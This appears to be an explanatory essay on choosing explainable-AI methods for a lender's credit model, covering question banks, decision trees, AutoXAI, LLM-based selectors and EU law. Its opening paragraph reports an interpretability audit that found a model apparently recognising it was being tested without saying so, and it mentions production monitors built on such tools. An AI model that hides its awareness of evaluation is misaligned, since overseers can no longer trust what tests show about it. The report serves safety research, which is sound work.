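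Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not write this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. They have released their code and trained versions of it for popular open models, so a lender that runs an open model could try the method.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, but turning a network's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

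## Decision guides that match methods to uses

A decision guide is a question list, table, tree or program that helps people choose an explanation method or library suited to their context of use. A lender could use one to choose methods for drafting a refusal letter, before testing the drafts. Published guides follow four main designs.

| Design | What the user supplies | How it picks | Result |
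|---|---|---|---|
| Question list | Questions that people ask about the model | Looks up each kind of question in a table of methods | Several candidate methods |
| Tree or table | The audience or the kind of explanation wanted, sometimes also the data and model | Fixed branches or rows | One method, or a few |
| Automated selector | The model, the data, the kind of explanation and a weight for each quality score | Searches for the highest weighted score | A ranking of methods, with settings |
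| Conversational selector | A question in ordinary words | A language model sorts the question into a type | An explanation from the method for that type |

### Question lists

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) introduced the best-known list, the XAI Question Bank, in *Questioning the AI*. They began by working out which questions each existing explanation method could answer. Six of the bank's nine categories are about the model's behaviour: how it works overall, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what it would do if the input changed, what would have to change to get a different output ("how to be that") and what could change without affecting the output ("how to still be this"). The other three are about the training data, the output and the model's performance.

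They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and collected 170 user questions. The bank's categories covered 124 of them, or 73%. Another 22 were too specific to one product to be useful elsewhere, and the other 24 led to five new question forms. This is good coverage for a list that started from the available methods, although the designers were speaking for their users.

The interviews also showed that people usually want an explanation so they can act on it. One designer worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. The user can do nothing about a delay caused by weather, but a quick phone call might fix a small problem.

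Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a four-step procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. A team collects users' questions, groups and ranks them, matches the most important groups to methods, and then designs and tests the result. Candidate methods for "why" questions include LIME, SHAP and showing similar past cases. The candidates for "how to be that" questions are mostly counterfactual methods.

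A team building a model to predict medical emergencies tried the procedure with nine doctors and research nurses, who came up with 54 questions. One participant asked 12, including why a patient was at risk, what might lower the risk, and who was in the training data. No single method answers all of these, so a guide that assigns one method to each kind of person would have left some of her questions unanswered.

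The table that matches questions to methods comes with a warning to use it as "a suggested guide only". It is based on surveys of methods and feedback from five data scientists and explainability researchers. A match means a method's output has the right form to answer the question, but the answer may still be wrong. The table lists both SHAP and LIME for "why" questions and includes no guidance on choosing between them or setting a baseline.

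*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found many papers that mentioned the bank but only a few that had used it to study what people want to know.

### Trees and tables

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the decision tree that comes with AI Explainability 360, IBM's explanation library. The user first chooses between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining the data and explaining the model. A user explaining a model next chooses a local or global explanation, then a readable model or a post hoc explanation. The last choice is the form of the explanation, such as features or similar cases.

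Each branch of the tree ends in one of the library's own methods, or in a question mark if the library has none. This makes the tree easy to use, but its advice depends on what one library contains and how well it is maintained. In *AI Explainability 360: Impact and Design*, a 2021 follow-up, the IBM team planned to release a version with four more methods that December. A year later, Le and colleagues were still reviewing the older version.

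The follow-up also describes a financial institution whose data scientists wanted to answer four questions about each of their models:

- Which features matter most in general?
- Which features drove this decision?
- Which small changes would alter it?
- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

The library had at least one method for each question. But the IBM team learned that its own toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so the good fit is partly circular.

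Retzlaff, Angerschmid and colleagues (2024) published a newer decision tree in *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* to help data scientists choose between six common tools based on their trade-offs. Some of the tools are post hoc and others are readable by design. The tree draws on published research and interviews with five experienced data scientists. Five people can point out practical problems, but they can't establish which tool works best, and data scientists are a poor guide to what a refused applicant would understand.

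Dhar and colleagues divide audiences by what they know as well as by what they want. A banker knows a lot about lending but little about models, a developer the reverse, and a customer little about either. They recommend SHAP and LIME for developers and auditors, but not for bankers or customers. In their table, they recommend only counterfactuals for people affected by a decision.

### Automated selectors

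Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace fixed advice with a search on the user's own model and data. Their program, AutoXAI, which they describe in *Why Should I Choose You?*, first asks what the user wants explained and in what form, using the XAI Question Bank for the first part. It discards methods that don't fit. For each method left, it tries different settings and looks for the highest value of

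$$A = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, s_q$$

where $c$ is the number of quality measures, $s_q$ is the rescaled score on measure $q$, and $w_q$ is the weight the user gives it.

In their main example, a doctor wants to know which features led a neural network to predict how a patient's diabetes would progress. The weights are 1 for robustness, 2 for faithfulness and 0.5 for brevity. AutoXAI compared LIME with Kernel SHAP, and these are four of the results:

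| Explanation | Robustness | Faithfulness | Brevity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, one feature | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME, three features | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME, five features | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| Kernel SHAP, one feature | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |

The top-ranked explanation includes only one feature, and it leads by only 0.004. If the weight on brevity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, an explanation with three features ranks first, and if the weight falls to zero, one with five does. Few doctors could say whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.4, so the choice of length is close to arbitrary. Cugny and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the doctor look at explanations of different lengths before choosing one.

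LIME's large lead over Kernel SHAP may also come from how faithfulness is measured. AutoXAI uses infidelity with small random changes to the input, which suits methods that estimate slopes. In the loan example, suppose both features fall by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.59. The gradient (5, 1) predicts a fall of 0.6, and the Shapley values (4, 1) predict 0.5. The squared error is 81 times larger for the Shapley values, even though they give each feature's exact contribution relative to the baseline. Cugny and colleagues suggest instead that the network may make little use of relationships between features. Whichever explanation is correct, flaws in the measures a selector optimises also affect its choices.

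With the same weights on a second diabetes dataset, the best scores were much closer, at 1.412 for LIME and 1.282 for Kernel SHAP. This is a good reason to search again for each new model.

AutoXAI can also show that a simple method is good enough. In another example, a computer-security manager wanted typical messages that would show where a spam filter went wrong. AutoXAI ranked k-medoids first, an old clustering method that Cugny and colleagues included only as a baseline. But k-medoids used 16 messages, and among results with five or fewer, a method designed for explanation ranked first.

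Cugny and colleagues sped up the search by stopping early and reusing earlier calculations. This cut the time for one robustness evaluation of LIME from 488 seconds to 1.2 seconds, with little change in the score.

### Conversational selectors and the selection problem

The newest design removes the menu of methods. Vlases and Morrison (2026) argue in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* that people often get unhelpful explanations because they, or the developers who choose for them, pick the wrong method. Their argument has three steps:

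1. Different methods answer different questions, so only some of them can resolve a particular uncertainty.
2. People express uncertainty in ordinary words, but conventional systems need a choice of method, so someone has to translate one into the other.
3. Most people can't be relied on to translate correctly.

In symbols, let $\omega$ stand for what the user is unsure about, including why they want to know, and let $E^*(\omega)$ be the set of methods that would resolve it. The selection problem occurs when the chosen method $\hat{e}$ is outside that set:

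$$\hat{e} \notin E^*(\omega)$$

The first two steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third. Vlases and Morrison point out that the XAI Question Bank exists because people need help with the translation, and that even people using the bank found some of its questions hard to tell apart. They also cite a catalogue of ways explanations fail, many of which could result from a poor choice of method. But an explanation can also fail because the method is inaccurate or the user misreads it. They report no measurement of how often people choose the wrong method, and they suggest that researchers measure this.

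They propose having a language model choose the method. In their medical-image example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorts each question into a type and sends it to one of four explanation methods. People who already know which method they want can still pick it directly.

This doesn't fully solve the problem they describe, because the language model is given the user's question but not the reason behind it. For example, two applicants might both ask "Why was I refused?" One thinks the lender has the wrong data and wants to challenge the decision, so a list of the factors used would help. The other wants to be approved next time and needs a counterfactual. Any rule that picks a single method from the question alone will fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison accept that people can ask the same question for different reasons, and suggest that a selector could ask about the user's goal. A more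 capable language model would probably sort questions better, but it would still have to ask what the user wants to do with the answer.

A conversational selector seems to suit the lender's engineers better than its applicants, because the engineers ask many different questions and can check the answers. If the explanation depends on how an applicant words a question, two people refused for the same reason could receive different explanations. The lender would also have to keep a record of every choice the selector made.

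### What European law requires

Whichever guide the lender uses, the GDPR entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result could be, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation.

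The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives people affected by decisions based on such systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the consumer credit directive described earlier may matter more for consumer loans.

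Under the AI Act's original timetable, most of the rules, including the right to an explanation in Article 86, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. The lender's lawyers should check the current text for the date rather than rely on a guide.

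Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act names an explanation method or library. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, offers technical teams a guide to choosing readable models and tools for explaining black boxes, but the guide isn't a statutory code. No library can ensure compliance with the AI Act on its own, even if its supplier advertises it as "AI Act compliant", because compliance depends on what the lender tells people and whether it is true.

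### Guides built around the AI Act

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) offers a flowchart for identifying the qualities an explanation should have. It condenses 17 properties from earlier work into six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness (whether lay people understand the explanation), verifiability (whether experts can compare it with what they know), actionability and scalability. Faithfulness is always required. The user finds which of the others apply by following one path from the type of high-risk system and another from the audience.

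For a loan decision, the first path leads to verifiability and actionability. The second path depends on who needs the explanation:

| Audience | Main purpose | Qualities to prioritise |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Learn how to change the decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
| Lender's staff using the model | Check the decision against their expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Auditor | Check compliance | Verifiability, scalability |
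| Developer | Improve the model | Actionability, scalability |

The user then looks for the method that has the most of these qualities and works with the model. The flowchart leaves this last step, the hardest, to the user. Krutský and colleagues describe counterfactuals as faithful, verifiable and highly interpretable. But the mathematical results showed that an ordinary counterfactual may reveal almost nothing about other inputs unless the lender can guarantee some property of the model.

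Neither path makes robustness a priority for the applicant, though Krutský and colleagues state that all six qualities matter in every case. This ranking is questionable for a refusal letter, because the German Credit applicant whose top three reasons changed completely between two SHAP runs would have had good reason to complain.

*MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader approach, describing a template for planning and documenting a high-risk system from design to retirement. For explanations, developers record the purpose, the form of the result, and whether the method works on any model, is local or global, and is post hoc. They also record how they tested the explanation's quality and usefulness and how they will present it. For example, if they need a local explanation that shows which features mattered, the template leads them to SHAP or LIME, and then to a score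 that combines fidelity and robustness.

The template makes testing part of choosing a method and recommends readable models wherever they are suitable. It also lets developers record several methods for different purposes. Its main weakness is that someone can fill in every field and still rely on a poor test. Elia and colleagues designed it mainly for neural networks and medicine, and they note that the structure for explanations needs testing on more cases.

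### The lender's case

The lender's model is an ensemble of decision trees, and the lender has to satisfy applicants, engineers and a regulator. The table below compares the results of AI Explainability 360's tree for choosing methods with those of the question list from Liao, Pribić and colleagues.

| Person and question | AI Explainability 360's tree | Question list |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant: "Why was I refused?" | Local, post hoc, features: CEM | LIME, SHAP, anchors or similar cases |
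| Applicant: "What would get me approved?" | The same branch: CEM | Counterfactuals, including CEM |
| Engineer: "Does the model rely on something it shouldn't?" | Global, post hoc: a simpler model or a plot | Feature importance, plots or rules |
| Engineer: "When is it likely to be wrong?" | No branch | Accuracy figures and the uncertainty of each prediction |
| Regulator: "How does it treat applicants in general?" | Global, post hoc, simpler model: ProfWeight or BRCG | Rules or a simpler model, plus documentation of the training data |

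The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) finds which of an applicant's features are enough to produce the decision and what would have to be absent for the decision to stay the same. ProfWeight uses a neural network to help train a simpler model, and BRCG learns a short set of rules.

The two guides broadly agree about the regulator. They differ more about the applicant, because the tree puts attributions and counterfactuals on the same branch, while the question list separates them. Arya and colleagues point out that developers may want to know where a model is more or less confident, but their tree has no branch for that, so the question list is better for this purpose.

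The tree also leads the lender to methods that don't fit its model. AI Explainability 360's implementation of CEM needs access to the model's internals, and CEM's search was designed for neural networks, which have useful gradients. ProfWeight needs a neural network. None of the tree's branches depends on the type of model, so the lender would discover the mismatch only when it tried to install and run the methods. BRCG would work, because the lender can train it on the model's decisions.

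Combining the guides with the earlier evidence gives the lender a reasonable set of candidates.

**For applicants**, the lender can run the model at every loan size where the decision could change, as described earlier, and state the largest loan it would have approved. This answers "What would get me approved?" exactly, at least for changes in loan size, without a general-purpose counterfactual library. For the main reasons in an American refusal notice, the lender can test TreeSHAP with a baseline of approved applicants.

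**For engineers**, the SHAP library is a sensible starting point because it is fast on tree models and engineers can check its hints by changing inputs. Plots of how the average score changes with each feature would also help them look for odd behaviour. The lender should also measure how often the model is wrong for different kinds of applicant, which requires no explanation method.

**The regulator** can train a short set of rules on the model's decisions and report how often the rules and the model agree, overall and for each group of applicants. If agreement is poor, the rules don't describe the model accurately. The regulator's own tests, such as changing only an applicant's recorded sex, don't depend on the rules being accurate.

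The lender should also try replacing the model with the rules. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition to explain predictions of whether people would repay a home-equity credit line. The IBM team entered a model with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model, and won first place in a test of the explanations. A lender that could accept losing about two percentage points of accuracy would not need most of the methods in the table.

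### Agreement, conflict and missing evidence

The guides agree that the choice should start with who wants the explanation and what they want to know. Most also recommend counterfactuals or similar explanations for people who want a different decision, and global explanations for people who oversee the model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the guides borrow from one another. For example, AutoXAI and the conversational selector both use the XAI Question Bank, and Liao worked on both the bank and the AI Explainability 360 tree.

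The guides disagree about SHAP. The question list offers it to anyone who asks "why", while Dhar and colleagues reserve it for developers and auditors, so the two guides could lead a user to opposite conclusions about whether SHAP suits a refused applicant. Dhar and colleagues also give SHAP as an example of a global method, whereas Arya and colleagues classify it as local. Both descriptions have some basis, because SHAP's values are local but its plots can combine many of them.

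The guides also differ on what to show loan officers. Arya and colleagues suggest similar applicants whom the model also approved, while Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals. Neither considers giving the officer only the risk score. Guides should include that option, because in the second study of fraud analysts, explanations did not detectably improve on the score alone and sometimes slowed the analysts down.

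The fixed guides leave out most of the evidence in the earlier sections. Their branches and tables don't cover baselines, software faults or the number of samples needed for a stable answer. The older guides predate some of this research, but people still use them and can easily mistake a method's place in a tree for an endorsement.

### Do people choose better with a guide?

There is no direct evidence that any of these guides leads people to better choices. The papers behind them support the guides with interviews, case studies and worked examples. None reports an experiment that gives one group the guide and another group only the methods' documentation, then compares how well their chosen explanations work. Vlases and Morrison leave the comparison between their selector and unaided choice to future work.

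A decision guide could help some practitioners. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, five of the 14 practitioners who had encountered conflicting explanations at work had no clear way to resolve them. But a guide could also make people overconfident, much as some data scientists trusted SHAP and InterpretML because they were popular.

The lender could run a small version of the experiment itself by planting several faults in copies of its model, letting half of its engineers use a guide to choose their methods, and counting the faults each half finds. A lender with only a few engineers would learn little about guides in general, but it might discover that its own engineers ignore the guide.

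### Fixed guides or tests on one's own model

The best argument for a fixed guide is that it can reveal that someone is answering the wrong question. A loan applicant may want to know how large a loan to ask for, which a benchmark comparing the faithfulness of two sets of Shapley values can't reveal. A guide also takes little effort to use, and a lender can follow it before seeing any results, which makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the most convenient reasons. The legal experts in the GDPR study raised this conflict of interest.

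A decision guide can't determine which method works best on a particular model. AutoXAI's results for LIME and Kernel SHAP varied between two diabetes datasets even with the same weights, and in Meta-Rank, method rankings rarely carried over from one network to another. A guide that always recommended one method would often be wrong, so the sensible guides recommend a shortlist.

An automated search takes few resources, but its results are only as good as the measures it uses. Tests with people are more convincing but need more participants than most teams expect. For example, suppose 60% of people who read the lender's current letter can correctly pick out an application the lender would approve, and the lender wants to know whether a new letter raises that share to 75%. With one answer per person, it needs about 150 people for each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference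 at the usual 5% significance level.

The FICO competition used a practical compromise. Its judges gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the model's output. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. Loan officers and applicants don't need to predict the model's output, and FICO didn't disclose the entries' scores, so the winning margin is unknown. But the lender could copy the format with a task from its own work, such as choosing which change to an application would get it approved.

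I would therefore use a guide to decide what each person needs to know and rule out methods that can't provide it, then test the two or three that remain. The lender should spend most of its testing budget on the refusal letter, because an applicant has only the letter and can't rerun the model to check a doubtful explanation, as an engineer can.
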